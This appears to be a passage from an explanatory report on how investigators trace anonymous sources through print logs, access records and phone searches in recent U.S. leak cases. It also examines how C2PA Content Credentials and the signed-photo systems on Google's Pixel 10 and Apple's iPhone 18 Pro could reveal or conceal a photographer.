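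In the retrieved copy of the report, Perez-Lugones had cropped one screenshot so that one of the four bullet points was illegible, and the Washington Post quoted only the other three. This connected the article to his particular copy, whereas an access log could connect him only to the report. The match is suggestive but not conclusive, because if the newspaper had the whole report and left out one bullet point at random, it would have left out the same one a quarter of the time.

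The FBI also watched Perez-Lugones himself. Starr described video of him at his desk handling a classified document and removing its classification markings. Copying a screen by hand leaves no print record, but on another day investigators saw him looking back and forth between a classified screen and a yellow notepad as he wrote. From 12 December, agents followed him every day from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and they later added a camera outside his home. They never saw him meet Natanson, so Johnson concluded that he was sending her the material electronically.

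On 8 January 2026, FBI agents stopped Perez-Lugones as he arrived home. He agreed to a search of his phone and unlocked it. In the encrypted messaging app Signal, the agents found a conversation with Natanson that included an image and a PDF with classified information. The messages were set to delete after a day, but they were recent enough to still be there. Signal's encryption prevents outsiders, including Signal, from reading messages in transit between phones, but it doesn't protect messages on a phone that has been unlocked.

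Prosecutors told a court that Perez-Lugones had admitted mishandling classified information, according to CP24's *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he ‘mishandled classified information’* (2026). The Department of Justice later announced his indictment on five counts of unlawfully transmitting national defence information and one of unlawfully retaining it. News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to include no plea or verdict.

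The Intercept presents the printer as the clue that pointed investigators to Perez-Lugones. This is possible, but the statements by Johnson and Starr do not establish which clue came first. When they wrote their statements, the FBI already had print records, access logs, video and the contents of Perez-Lugones's phone, all of which pointed to him.

### The search of Hannah Natanson's home

As part of the investigation, FBI agents searched reporter Natanson's home on 14 January 2026 and took two laptops, a phone, a portable drive, a recording device and an exercise watch. She had received information from more than 1,200 confidential sources at over 120 agencies and subagencies, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia.

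A magistrate judge rejected the government's first proposed warrants, partly because the government seemed to be trying to collect information about Natanson's sources. The approved version covered only records received from or relating to Perez-Lugones since 1 October 2025. The judge approved it partly because Perez-Lugones and Natanson used Signal and had set their messages to disappear, a precaution meant to protect the source.

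But agents cannot take only the relevant files from a house when those files are on a laptop with everything else. The court estimated that the devices might hold only a handful of relevant documents among more than a thousand irrelevant ones. The government proposed having a separate team of its own sort them. In February, the magistrate judge ruled that the court should sort them instead, and on 4 May the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld that decision.

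Natanson had written in the Washington Post that she tried to protect her sources by keeping notes on an encrypted drive, never writing down anyone's name and labelling her Signal conversations by agency. She had also asked government employees to send a picture of their government identity card, as Johnson noted in the application to search her home. A reporter can use such a picture to confirm that a source works for the government, but if it stays on the reporter's phone, so can anyone who seizes and unlocks the phone.

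### Who read the report, and who knew the reporter

Investigators can also narrow down a much larger group of possible sources than the six people who had printed Winner's report. Prosecutors accused Stephen Kim of leaking an intelligence report behind a June 2009 news article. According to an FBI affidavit in his case, more than 95 people besides Kim had opened the report earlier on the day the article was published. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) wrote that the affidavit highlighted the government's ability to match downloads from classified networks with communications outside them.

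The affidavit also concerned the reporter, James Rosen. The Federation argued that the affidavit nearly erased the traditional distinction between a source, who has promised to keep secrets, and a journalist. Natanson's case raised the same problem more than a decade later.

The FBI used a similar method in October 2026, when it arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor who had worked for the CIA. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) accuses him of giving classified information to a person who repeatedly posted it to an online publication. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) identifies the person as a journalist with whom he was romantically involved and the publication as a Substack newsletter.

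Investigators matched information in at least five articles to the agency's classified reports and then checked who had opened those reports, so they did not need marks in a leaked file. Database logs showed that Brinksman had accessed five such reports outside the scope of his work. Phone records showed that he was in contact with the journalist around the times he viewed them. Investigators also used building access records and emails.

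Reading the newsletter at work also left a record. At most six people opened its page from the government facility between March and October 2026. Among them, investigators identified only Brinksman as having accessed all five reports and viewed all five articles.

Five articles can identify a source far more effectively than one. Suppose that 1,000 people can open a collection of reports, and each person has a one in ten chance of opening any particular report. About 100 people will have opened the report behind the first article. If their choices are independent, the expected number who have opened the reports behind all five articles is

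1,000 × 0.1⁵ = 0.01

so a person who had opened them all would stand out. Real choices are not independent, because colleagues who work on the same subject read many of the same reports. The calculation works better against someone who reads outside their job, as prosecutors allege that Brinksman did. The same suspicion fell on Winner and Perez-Lugones, whose duties gave them no reason to read the reports.

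The journalist's byline linked the articles, as a reused signing key links files. Even if a source sends each document through a different channel and removes all its metadata, an employer can still compare the access logs for everything the same reporter publishes.

The case against Brinksman is recent and untested in court, and some of the evidence is ambiguous. The FBI found that he and the journalist had exchanged edits on a Google document before one article appeared, but investigators had not identified any classified information in that article. An email in which he described helping a journalist he was dating to start a publication confirms the relationship but does not show that he leaked anything.

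### Missing evidence and Content Credentials

Court filings describe only part of an investigation. Garrick and Johnson both wrote that they were including enough facts to justify a warrant, not everything they knew. An agent who has six names from a print log has little reason to disclose another method that identified the same person. The Winner filings don't mention tracking dots, but this is weaker evidence that investigators didn't use them than it would be if the filings were complete.

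Several clues usually appear together, so it is hard to say how much any one of them contributed. Winner's case involved creases, print records, emails and a postmark, followed by a confession. Without one of these, the FBI might have been delayed by a day or by much longer, and the filings don't show which. Even an accurate list of the evidence doesn't show the order in which investigators found it.

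Prosecutions also document the searches that succeeded. An employer that fails to find a source has no reason to publish the attempt, and one that quietly dismisses an employee may never explain how it identified them. The criminal case concerns only one of Natanson's more than 1,200 sources, by her own figure, which gives some idea of how much remains unknown to the public. The figure can't be used to calculate a rate of exposure, because many of the other sources may never have leaked a document or been investigated.

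The workplaces in the four prosecutions were also unusual. American agencies closely log access to classified reports, and the FBI has the staff to follow a suspect for weeks. The hospital employee who filmed the chained fire exit would probably face a less thorough search, though an email to the reporter from her work computer could still identify her.

None of these cases involved Content Credentials. The documents were mostly internal reports, and the photographs had ordinary metadata. The cases therefore provide no direct evidence of how often signed provenance data exposes sources, but they do suggest that the risk of exposure depends heavily on who keeps the records linking an identifier to a person. Employers held those records in the Winner and Perez-Lugones cases. For a signed photograph, the certificate issuer may hold them.

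## What a C2PA file can reveal under the standard

A photograph can comply with the C2PA standard without containing anyone's name, but it must contain a certificate, a unique identifier and the name of the program that signed it. The standard also recommends that the program contact outside servers. Whether any of this identifies a source depends largely on choices that the standard leaves to the makers of phones, cameras and software.

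Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification, dated 5 January 2026, sets the rules (C2PA, 2026). It uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. It shows what a compliant product has to do and what it is free to do, but not what a product does by default. Two phones could both comply even if one recorded the location of every picture and the other never did.

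Kaye and Dixon (2025) examined an earlier version of the standard, 2.1, in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, written for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. Between October 2023 and May 2025, they read specifications, developer documents and academic papers, followed public discussions among developers, and interviewed people who had helped design or use the standard. They did not run tests, so most of their findings also concern what could happen.

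### Inside a manifest

A manifest has three parts. The assertions are individual statements, such as a capture time. The claim lists those assertions with a hash of each. The claim signature is a digital signature on the claim. If somebody changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and if they change the claim to match, the signature no longer validates.

The table shows what version 2.3 asks for in a newly signed photograph.

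| Item | Status | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier for the manifest | Required | Which entry in a server's records concerns this file |
| Name of the signing program | Required | The app or camera software |
| Program version and operating system | Optional | A smaller group of devices |
| Hash of the file's content | Required | Whether two people have the same file |
| Record that a program created or opened the file | Required | Whether there was an earlier file |
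| Capture details from ordinary metadata | Recommended if the signer can vouch for them | Time, place and camera |
| Thumbnail | Optional | A small copy of the picture |
| Signer's certificate | Required | Who or what holds the signing key |
| Trusted time-stamp | Recommended | When the program signed the file |
| Certificate status from the issuer | Recommended if the issuer offers it | When the program contacted the issuer |
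| Watermark or fingerprint | Optional | A link to a manifest stored elsewhere |

Suppose the hospital employee had taken a still photograph of the chained fire exit with a phone that signs its pictures. The specification recommends that the signing program copy ordinary metadata, such as Exif values, into a signed assertion. C2PA's example of a photograph's manifest includes camera details and the GPS location. Her photograph would then contain the location twice, and if she deleted the Exif entry, the signed copy would remain.

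Deleting the Exif entry could also spoil the authentication. The specification recommends that the hash of the file cover ordinary metadata where possible, so that any change to it can be detected. If her phone worked this way, removing the location would break the match between photograph and manifest, and a stranger might not be able to tell this harmless edit from a doctored picture. Version 2.2, released in May 2025, allowed programs to leave ordinary metadata out of one common type of hash. Each program's developer decides whether to do so, and she would have to know that choice to tell whether removing the location would break the match.

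When a program edits a signed picture, it should keep the older manifest and add a new one. Manifests can include thumbnails of both the new picture and the one it came from, so if a source crops out a window that shows her reflection, a thumbnail might still contain the reflection.

The claim separates assertions that the signer vouches for from those that came from elsewhere, such as a typed caption. This affects who is responsible for an error, but readers can see both kinds. Makers can also define their own assertions and add extra fields to the description of the signing program. A compliant file could therefore contain a serial number or an account name, although the standard requires neither.

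Leaked files are often documents. Some programs save changes to a PDF by adding them to the end of the file, which leaves a manifest in an earlier part valid and readable. Version 2.3 of the standard also lets programs embed a manifest in plain text, a format the World Privacy Forum had listed as unable to hold one. The manifest is a run of invisible characters, so an employee who copied a whole memo into an email could copy its manifest without seeing it.

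### The certificate

When the claim is complete, the program signs it with the signer's private key. It must then add the signer's certificate and those of any authorities between the signer and the top-level issuer. Anyone who receives the file can read these certificates.

The certificate does not usually name the photographer. *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the core signature comes from the vendor whose software or hardware created the claim. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which published it, is a separate body that writes optional additions to C2PA manifests.

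A certificate without a personal name can still identify someone if she is the only person who uses it. The specification's certificate rules do not prevent a company from using one certificate for all its customers, one for each device or a new one for each file, and they do not limit how many files a certificate can sign. A certificate shared by many phones conceals a source better than one used only by her phone, but it may still narrow the group of possible sources.

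At the hospital, six people were on duty and carried the right model of phone. Suppose the maker divides phones of that model at random among 50 certificates. Each of the other five people would have a 2 per cent chance of sharing the source's certificate, so there would be a 90 per cent chance (0.98⁵) that none of them did. In that case, an employer that could find out which certificate each phone held would have only one candidate. If every phone of that model used the same certificate, the certificate would reveal only the model.

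A certificate also has start and end dates. If it lasts only a few hours, those dates show roughly when the source signed the file, even if she removes the capture time.

C2PA defines three results when a verifier's software checks a manifest's hashes, signature and certificate chain. A well-formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A valid one also has a matching signature and a certificate that was in date and not revoked. A trusted one is valid and has a certificate that leads back to an authority the verifier accepts.

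A source could make her own certificate under an invented name and produce a manifest that was valid but not trusted. The specification allows verifiers to keep a private list of certificates they trust, and compares this list to an address book. A reporter could add the source's certificate after confirming privately that it was hers, and then recognise her later files without involving an issuer. The public would have no such assurance, and reusing the certificate would link her files to one another.

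### Requests to servers

To get the recommended time-stamp, the signing program sends the time-stamp authority a hash computed from the signature, and the authority returns a signed statement of the time. The authority never receives the picture, but it can see the network address that sent the request. If it keeps a log of these requests, someone with both the log and the published file could match the file to its request.

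Makers have a good reason to follow this recommendation, because a manifest without a time-stamp stops being valid when its certificate expires. But the source's phone does not have to request the time-stamp. Since version 2.2, the standard has allowed another program to add one later in an update manifest, which adds information without changing the picture. If the newspaper did this for the hospital photograph, the log would show the newspaper's address. The time-stamp would prove only that the signed photograph existed when the newspaper made the request, possibly days after she took it on Tuesday morning.

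If the certificate's issuer runs a status service, the signing program should use it to check that the certificate is still valid and store the answer in the file. The issuer can learn from this request when a device is about to sign and from which network address. A phone that repeated the check for every picture would give the issuer a fairly complete record of when its owner took photographs.

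Checking a file can also leave records. If the file contains no usable response from the service that reports whether its signing certificate has been revoked, the verifier's software may contact that service. C2PA made this request optional because it "can reveal to an observer the identity of the asset being validated". A reporter who checked a leaked photograph online could alert the issuer that somebody was examining it. If an issuer ran such a service for one-use certificates, like those on Google's Pixel 10 phones, each request could concern only one file.

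Some files contain the address of a manifest on a server instead of the manifest itself. If the verifier's software finds no manifest in the file, it should try that address, and the server can log the request. If the address were unique to one copy, the log would show when somebody checked that copy and from which network.

The server hosting a file's remote manifest might belong to the source's employer, especially if the file is an internal document. The Intercept alerted the NSA by showing it the report that Reality Winner had sent. Verification software could alert an employer without the reporter's knowledge by fetching the manifest. C2PA's stated privacy goal is to give users control over their information, "including consumption data", but its rules do not require software to warn users before fetching a remote manifest.

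### Recovering a manifest after its removal

Social networks and other services often strip metadata, including the manifest, from uploaded files. C2PA offers two optional ways to find the manifest again. A program can hide a reference to the manifest in the picture as a watermark, or it can compute a fingerprint, a type of soft hash, from the picture's appearance.

Both methods work only if somebody has stored a copy of the manifest in a repository. A person who finds the stripped picture can use software to read the watermark or recompute the fingerprint, then send the result to the repository and receive the manifest. Digimarc, a watermarking company, says version 2.1 introduced a list of supported watermarking technologies and a standard web interface for retrieving manifests.

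Recovery could undo the "clean slate stamping" that IPTC recommends to newsrooms. Stripping the C2PA metadata from the hospital photograph does not remove a watermark from the picture. The newspaper also cannot remove a fingerprint, because anyone can compute one from the published image. If the original manifest were in a public repository, a reader could recover the capture time and the source's certificate after the newspaper had deleted both.

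Such a match is weaker evidence than an exact hash, and the specification forbids using a watermark or fingerprint in place of such a hash. Similar pictures can produce similar fingerprints. However, an employer looking for a source may need only a lead, which it could then check against staff rotas or door records.

The risk also depends on how many manifests repositories hold. The World Privacy Forum found that few outside repositories existed when its technical research ended in May 2025, so many manifests may have existed only inside their files. However, it found that one large content delivery network, a company that stores copies of websites' files around the world, automatically kept all the images it had transformed, including their C2PA metadata. A repository's operator decides who can search it and may log their searches.

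### Names in C2PA files

In an earlier specification, C2PA described provenance as a way to disclose "who created or changed an asset". The corresponding sentence in version 2.3 covers only what happened to the file and how.

In version 2.0 of its standard, released in January 2024, C2PA removed the field that listed the actors behind each edit and another field that identified people. It also stated that "actor" no longer represented humans and organisations. C2PA calls this "a significant departure from previous versions" in the specification. According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA wanted to separate how a file was made from who made it, partly to avoid exposing creators who were at risk.

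The new vocabulary is inconsistent, since the version 2.3 glossary still defines an actor as human or non-human and lists the person using a camera or editing program as an example. Removing the fields matters more in practice, because the core standard no longer has a dedicated place for the name of the person who made each edit.

The certificate used to sign a file can contain a person's name. C2PA's own trust list is for authorities that certify hardware and software, but verifiers should let users add other authorities, including those that issue certificates for email or document signing, which often name a person. C2PA's harms assessment warns that governments could issue certificates to all their citizens and that some governments could use them to persecute journalists.

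Most people who want their name on a file would use CAWG's identity assertion, which lets them prove that they control a digital identity and describe their role in making the file. CAWG formed a month after version 2.0 of the C2PA standard appeared, partly to continue the work on identity that C2PA had dropped. It approved version 1.0 of its own specification on 9 September 2024.

The World Privacy Forum describes how this works in a draft of version 1.1, which relies on an intermediary called an identity claims aggregator:

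1. The aggregator collects evidence of a photographer's identity from other services, such as a social network or a company that checks identity documents.
2. It verifies each piece of evidence and keeps the result, or access to it, for later use.
3. When the photographer creates a file with a participating tool, the aggregator issues a credential for that file alone. The credential lists the verified identities and when they were checked.
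4. The tool adds the credential to the manifest.

The identities can include government documents, professional memberships, social media accounts and digital wallets. A pseudonymous account may suit a photographer who wants to build a reputation without using her legal name. But the aggregator may know that the account and a driving licence belong to the same person, and it takes part each time she signs a file this way. If it keeps records, a court could order it to disclose her name and a list of the files she signed this way, even though the files show only her pseudonym.

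Someone could also try to copy an identity assertion from one file into another to make it appear that a photographer took a picture she had never seen. CAWG's specification requires systems to prevent this. C2PA files don't have to contain an identity assertion, so the simplest protection for an anonymous source is to leave it out, provided that her software does not add one automatically.

### Redaction and newsroom signatures

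The standard allows people to remove some information after signing, which C2PA calls redaction. A program can delete an assertion from an older manifest when it adds a new manifest, but it cannot redact the new one. Every redaction therefore needs another signature, either from the source's own software or from somebody who already has the full file.

The new manifest must list each deleted assertion, including its type and the identifier of the manifest it came from. C2PA says this lets people and machines decide whether the removal was acceptable. Someone who checks the redacted hospital photograph would learn that it once had a metadata assertion, but not what the assertion contained. They might still guess that somebody wanted to hide a time or place.

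The older claim also keeps a hash of the deleted assertion. Programs may mix random data into an assertion before hashing it, which can make guesses about the deleted content harder to test, but the specification does not require this.

Redaction removes whole assertions. If one assertion contains both the location and the camera model, a program that hides only the location has to delete that assertion and add a new one with the camera model. The specification does not allow programs to redact the record of edits or the hash that ties the manifest to the picture.

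Redacting the metadata leaves the certificate in place, along with any time-stamp stored with the signature. A source could remove a capture time of 3:10 but leave a time-stamp of 3:11. A program can delete an entire older manifest, including its certificate, if it redacts the assertion that refers to that manifest and nothing else refers to it. Even then, any copy the source sent earlier remains unredacted.

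Leaving the information out at capture avoids these problems, because the file then has no list of deletions to show that something is missing. The specification also permits custom assertions that contain encrypted data. A maker could use one to share the exact location only with a newsroom, though ordinary verification software could not read it.

A newsroom can hide more about a source by signing the file under its own name. If it only adds its signature to the source's file, her earlier manifest and certificate should remain there. If it uses clean slate stamping, its new manifest can record that it opened a picture of unknown provenance, and her certificate is lost unless a watermark or fingerprint leads to a stored copy of the original manifest.

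The newsroom may want to keep that original as evidence. The World Privacy Forum describes a broadcaster that used C2PA throughout production and kept the provenance data in "sidecar" files, separate from the video, which makes it easier to publish the video without the data. But the complete record would still be in the archive, and investigators could seize it, as the FBI seized Hannah Natanson's laptops.

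### Who controls what a file records

C2PA's guiding principles call for respecting privacy and personal control of data. Its specification strongly encourages, but does not require, product makers to let creators and publishers control whether a file includes certain provenance data. But under C2PA's separate user experience guidance, according to the World Privacy Forum, products must disclose what data they collect and get the creator's clear consent before they start collecting it.

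Kaye and Dixon concluded that these measures offer some protection, but that actual products could override them. C2PA cannot police everyone who uses an open standard, but it has some influence through its trust list. A conformance programme for the authorities on that list opened in June 2025, too late for Kaye and Dixon to review. An election expert who had tested C2PA on an observation mission feared that wider adoption would increase "the threat of persecution through metadata", because metadata can identify a particular phone and its owner.

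The World Privacy Forum also warned that the system could count against files with missing or unrecognised credentials. An example in C2PA's display guidance for version 2.0 shows a signature from an untrusted party as an "invalid" step in the file's history. If a source made her own certificate to stay anonymous, her footage could receive that label even if it was real.

The review describes the specifications as allowing metadata that persistently attaches people and their identities to content. The standard does permit this, but a compliant file does not have to identify anyone. A file includes a name only through an optional feature, such as an identity assertion, a typed caption or a personal certificate.

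A C2PA drafter interviewed for the review drew a similar distinction in response to a different criticism, that people had obtained valid credentials for forged pictures in tests. The drafter said that most of these tests reflected particular products and that critics should evaluate the specification separately. This is a reasonable defence of the specification, but a source's anonymity depends on the phone she uses.

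What a file reveals also depends on who chooses the signing tool. C2PA's implementation guidance describes adoption as "opt-in". In July 2026, C2PA announced deployment guidance for businesses, publishers and governments that covers choosing tools that attach and preserve credentials by default. Adoption is still opt-in for an organisation that chooses such a tool, but its employees may have no say. If a hospital set its computers to sign every document, an employee who leaked a safety report would depend on privacy settings that the hospital controlled.

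## Phones and cameras that sign photographs at capture

Google and Apple sell phones that can sign a photograph without giving the public a way to link it to the phone's other pictures. Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, uses a new key for every picture. On Apple's iPhone 18 Pro, released in September 2026, a finished picture has a signature that all customers share. The two companies could trace a picture much more easily than the public could. Google promises not to keep the records it would need to do this, while Apple keeps a private record of which camera sensor took which photograph. Professional cameras usually sign many pictures with one key, so anyone can link those pictures to each other.

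### The Pixel 10's one-use keys

The Pixel 10's camera app attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG photograph it takes, as Google explains in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). The owner does not have to turn anything on. This helps a source slightly, because a signed picture shows only that somebody used a Pixel, not that they took special care to prove the picture was authentic.

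Google runs the certificate authority that issues the certificates. It has to refuse requests from impostors, and the common way to do this is to make people sign in to an account. Google decided against that because its servers would then hold a record linking each person to their certificates. The phone proves that it is genuine through device attestation instead:

1. The phone's security chip, the Titan M2, creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one.
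2. The phone sends the public key to Google with statements that its hardware has signed.
3. Google checks that the request comes from a real phone that started up securely with an approved version of Android, and how recently the phone received security updates. It also checks that a registered app made the request and that the private key is inside the chip.
4. Google issues a certificate, and the phone uses it for exactly one picture.

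The last step stops anyone from using a shared key to link a picture the owner posts anonymously to one under her real name.

The phone can also sign photographs offline. Since a C2PA file has to include the signer's certificate, the phone must store unused certificates before it goes offline. It also needs a trusted time-stamp, which most signing programs request from a server. The Pixel 10 makes its own time-stamps, using a clock that the owner cannot change. The clock synchronises with a trusted source when the phone is online and keeps running offline until somebody switches the phone off.

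Because of this clock, the device does not notify an outside server when the hospital employee photographs the fire exit. But the file contains a trustworthy capture time, which the hospital can compare with its staff rota.

Lynch and Hanna do not explain which key signs the time-stamps or how often that key changes. If one phone used the same time-stamp key for many pictures, the key would link them even if each picture had its own certificate. Google's general claim that nobody can relate one image to another implies that it has avoided this problem. An independent researcher could test the claim by comparing files from several phones.

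### What Google could still recognise

Google calls it "cryptographically impossible" to link two pictures through their keys. The claim is sound for somebody who has only the files, because the chip creates each pair of keys separately and one public key reveals nothing about another. However, two pictures could still be linked by a shared location, a shared reflection or the sensor noise that forensic examiners compare.

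Google's certificate authority receives every public key before certifying it, and the same key later appears in the published picture. If Google had stored the key with the details of the request, it could look up where the request came from. And if a phone asked for several certificates at once, Google could see that they all went to the same phone. This makes it harder to accept a second claim by Lynch and Hanna, that owners can use the feature "without fear that another person or Google" could link their images to them or to one another.

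Google says it has a strict policy against its certificate authorities logging information, such as network addresses, that could tie a certificate to a user. The lack of an account gives firmer protection, because the request contains no name for Google to log. But a network address can identify someone nearly as well as a name if it belongs to their home broadband.

If Google follows its policy, a court that demands old records will get nothing useful. The policy can't protect future pictures if Google changes it, a government orders the company to start logging, or an intruder copies the requests as they arrive. One-use keys do not protect against any of these. Some cryptographic schemes could stop an issuer from recognising a credential it had granted, but Google does not describe using one.

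The public evidence for this comes mostly from Google. C2PA's conformance programme gave Google's camera app its highest current rating, Assurance Level 2, which concerns how well the phone protects its keys and proves that its software is genuine. The rating is not evidence about what Google's servers log, and Lynch and Hanna cite no outside audit of the no-logging policy.

### Apple's digital negative

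Apple announced its own system, Apple Reference Image, on 9 September 2026. In a technical post six days later, Apple (2026) criticised systems built on the C2PA standard for attaching provenance data only after the phone has processed the picture, because an attacker who controlled the operating system could alter the picture before it was signed. Apple also argued that these systems can endanger photographers by tying an image to a particular device or person. This second criticism is fair for a camera that signs everything with one key, but the Pixel 10 shows that a phone can follow the standard without creating such a public link.

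Each sensor in Apple's system creates its own key pair when it first starts up on the production line, and the private key never leaves the sensor, according to Sam Gregory's *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). Gregory works at WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Apple certifies the public key and records which sensor and security chip belong to the same phone, so that it can later detect whether someone has moved the sensor to another device.

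The owner has to turn the feature on in the settings and then choose Reference mode in the camera app. The sensor restarts in a state where its own software cannot modify the pixels, and it signs them immediately after capture, before the operating system receives them. The security chip signs the few facts that come from elsewhere in the phone, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom.

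The phone then stores the signed data alongside the ordinary photograph as a large, unprocessed file, which Apple calls a digital negative. The owner can still edit the ordinary photograph.

Apple determines the capture time from time-stamps that it signs, not from the phone's clock. The phone requests a time-stamp every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. After taking a picture, it requests another. The picture must have been taken between the two. If the employee's phone received one time-stamp at 2:58 and the next at 3:12, the reference image would prove that she took the photograph within those 14 minutes.

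If the phone is offline, the two times can be hours apart. When the phone cannot verify the earlier time-stamp, the system uses 31 March 2026, a date before the feature existed, according to Rechsteiner (2026) in *«Apple Reference Image»*, a report for the Swiss site macprime. A wide window between the two times is weaker evidence of when a photograph was taken, but it hides a source better. If the employee's phone had been offline until the day shift arrived, the window alone would not show that she worked the night shift, though the ordinary version of her photograph could still contain the exact minute she took it.

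The phone requests the time-stamps using Oblivious HTTP, which sends each encrypted request through a relay. The relay receives the phone's network address but cannot decrypt the request, while the time-stamp service can decrypt the request but does not receive the address. Their operators could match a request to an address only by sharing their records.

The negative is dangerous for an anonymous source. It has the signature of one particular sensor, and the owner can share it undeveloped. A reader's comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's post *Apple's Verified Photography System* (2026) quotes a warning from Apple's support pages that a photograph shared before development may include "sensitive information about your device, such as the serial number". It may also include the whole frame, whatever the zoom setting. If the employee had zoomed in on the chain to keep a colleague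 out of the picture, the colleague could still be in the negative.

Photographers have long treated negatives as proof, so a source who wants to give a reporter the strongest evidence might well think of sending the digital equivalent, the original signed file, which is the version that identifies her phone.

### One signature for every customer

A negative becomes a reference image only if the owner asks for it. The phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, Apple servers that the company says its own staff cannot look into. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), which describes a privacy notice in a test version of Apple's software, the upload includes the raw image, the time window, and the sensor's signatures and unique hardware identifiers.

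The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the security chip come from the same phone. A neural network then scores whether the data has the physical characteristics of a real Apple sensor. If the negative passes, the servers do the minimum processing needed to make it viewable. They work out the full colour of each pixel, adjust the tones and compress the result into a JPEG, which Apple's signing service then signs.

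This last signature comes from Apple, not the phone, and Gregory reports that the same one appears on all reference images. A reader who checks the employee's picture learns that it came from an iPhone 18 Pro or Pro Max and when she could have taken it. The signature doesn't divide the owners of those phones into smaller groups, but it would if Apple had spread the phones across 50 certificates.

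The signature combines a conventional method with one that should resist attacks by quantum computers, so that people can still rely on it decades later. Rechsteiner writes that viewing a reference image requires Apple's 2026 operating systems, and Apple (2026) offers other developers tools to display the images in apps for those systems. An editor without a recent Apple device would need a colleague with one to check the picture.

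Choosing Reference mode may itself reduce the number of possible sources. Suppose the employee was again one of six people on duty with the right phone, and each of the other five had a one in ten chance of ever having turned the feature on. There would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that none of them had, which would leave the employee as the only candidate. The hospital would need to examine the phones or ask their owners to find this out, but that is not difficult with six people.

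### Apple's record of sensors and photographs

Apple defines privacy in two parts. First, "an outside observer" cannot tell whether the same device took any two reference images. Second, neither Apple nor anyone else can see the contents of an image. The first part does not promise that Apple itself cannot link images from the same device, whereas Google says that even Google cannot link a customer's pictures.

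Apple's revocation service "must maintain a private record of photo GUIDs and associated sensors", according to a passage that Schneier quotes from the company's technical post. A GUID is a long identifier that belongs to one photograph. Apple therefore knows which photographs came from the same sensor, though the service never receives the pictures and the public has no access to the record.

Schneier writes in his summary that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. A reader pointed out that Apple promises the opposite in its post. The reader was right that the public cannot link images this way, but Schneier's summary is accurate if he meant that Apple can.

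As far as Apple has described it, the record of sensors contains no names. But Apple also has the factory record that pairs each sensor with a phone, and it presumably knows who bought or registered many of its phones. Someone who could compel Apple to produce all three sets of records could trace a published photograph from its identifier to a customer. With only the record of sensors, they could request the identifiers of the same sensor's other Reference mode photographs and look for one posted under a real name.

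The notice in the test version partly describes what else Apple receives. MacRumors lists sensor data, a hash and the result of the assessment, but not the raw photograph. 9to5Mac, reporting on the same software in August 2026, describes "certain sensor information and photo metadata" being sent to Apple. Neither report specifies how long Apple keeps this data.

Outsiders have examined Private Cloud Compute, but before Reference Image launched. *Unlocking Apple’s Private Cloud Compute (2026)*, an independent analysis from May, describes the system's central promise as storing no user data and keeping a user's input separate from their account. Most of the specifications are public, but the analysis found that the compiled programs are hard to read and that outsiders cannot rebuild them from source code to check that the two match. This weakens Apple's assurance that experts can examine the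 software.

Apple (2026) has also published an outside auditor's report on Apple's controls over the system that sets up these servers. The audit assessed security, processing integrity and confidentiality for the year to 30 April 2026. Neither the audit nor the analysis could have tested how Apple handles the record of sensors and photographs, because no customer had yet taken a reference image.

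Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute servers to keep pictures separate from customers' accounts. Even if the servers work exactly as Apple describes, the record still exists, and the sensor's hardware identifier, which stays the same for the life of the phone, works much like an account number.

### What a reference image cannot prove or hide

Gregory welcomes most of Apple's design. The design does not tie trust in an image to the photographer's identity or rely on location, which is often inaccurate and can endanger people. WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group that builds privacy software, had argued for a similar mode on every camera since the early 2010s and talked to Apple about it in 2016 or 2017.

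He also points out that whatever the owner removes from the ordinary photograph stays in the reference image. This is useful when someone has deleted a weapon from a picture, but it is a problem for a source who has blurred a colleague's face or her own name badge, because the only version with Apple's signature still shows them. She can prove to the public that the photograph is authentic only by publishing the unblurred version. A newsroom could examine the reference image privately and publish the edited photograph, but the public would again have to trust the newsroom.

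A more familiar trick is to photograph a screen that shows a fake image. The sensor would sign the result as a real capture, because it did record the light from the screen. Gregory notes that Apple's technical post does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for this, although makers of specialist camera apps have checked for it for some time. Apple keeps the details of its analysis private to make it harder to defeat, so outsiders can't read the code to find out.

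Developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised the same objection, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). They also objected that the guarantee of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, and doubted whether identity verification was the right use for the system. The dependence on Apple's cloud is the most serious of these objections for a source. A phone that could finish the picture itself would not have to send its sensor's identifier to anyone, but Apple uses its servers because it wants the result to be reliable even if somebody has taken control of the phone.

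Availability also depends on where a person lives. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reported that the feature would not be available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements. In the European Union, users could develop and view reference images at launch, but not take them.

### Cameras made for professionals

Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon all chose the C2PA standard for their cameras. Each camera usually has its own private key, which the maker certifies, according to the software engineer Goedecke's blog. This is a general description, and individual brands may manage their keys differently.

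If a camera signs every photograph with the same key, that key links all the pictures a photographer takes with it, including those she publishes anonymously. Replacing the certificate once a year would limit the linking to pictures taken in the same year.

Exif also has a field for the camera body's serial number, which professional cameras commonly fill in. As with a location, deleting the number from the Exif data does not remove any copy the camera has put in a signed assertion.

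Access to signing has differed between brands. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first camera with Content Credentials built in, and buyers could simply turn them on. Sony's cameras needed a digital signature licence, which the company at first gave to selected news organisations. Canon also began with news organisations. In August 2025, Nikon opened its service to owners of one model, the Z6III, who had to register through an online account to get a certificate.

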